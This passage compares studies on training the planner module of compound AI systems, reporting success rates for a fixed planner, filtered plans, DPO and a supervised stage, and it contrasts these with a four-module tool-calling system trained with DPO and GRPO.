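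The same study gives stronger evidence that training the planner helps. When the network was trained for the same amount in each case, the success rate on new combinations of goals was 0.11 with a fixed planner, 0.10 when the researchers only filtered out poor plans, and 0.17 when they trained the planner with DPO. DPO also depended on an earlier supervised stage, in which the planner learned to reproduce its initial plans. In a separate test on simple instructions, the success rate after two rounds was 0.45 with both stages, 0.39 without DPO, and 0.13 without the supervised stage.

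Truong and colleagues found the opposite order in their four-module system, although they trained on fewer of the runs with DPO than with GRPO. The planner study trained one module against a separate network, while Truong and colleagues trained a system that called tools over several turns. The two studies differ too much for their results to show which loss suits compound systems better.
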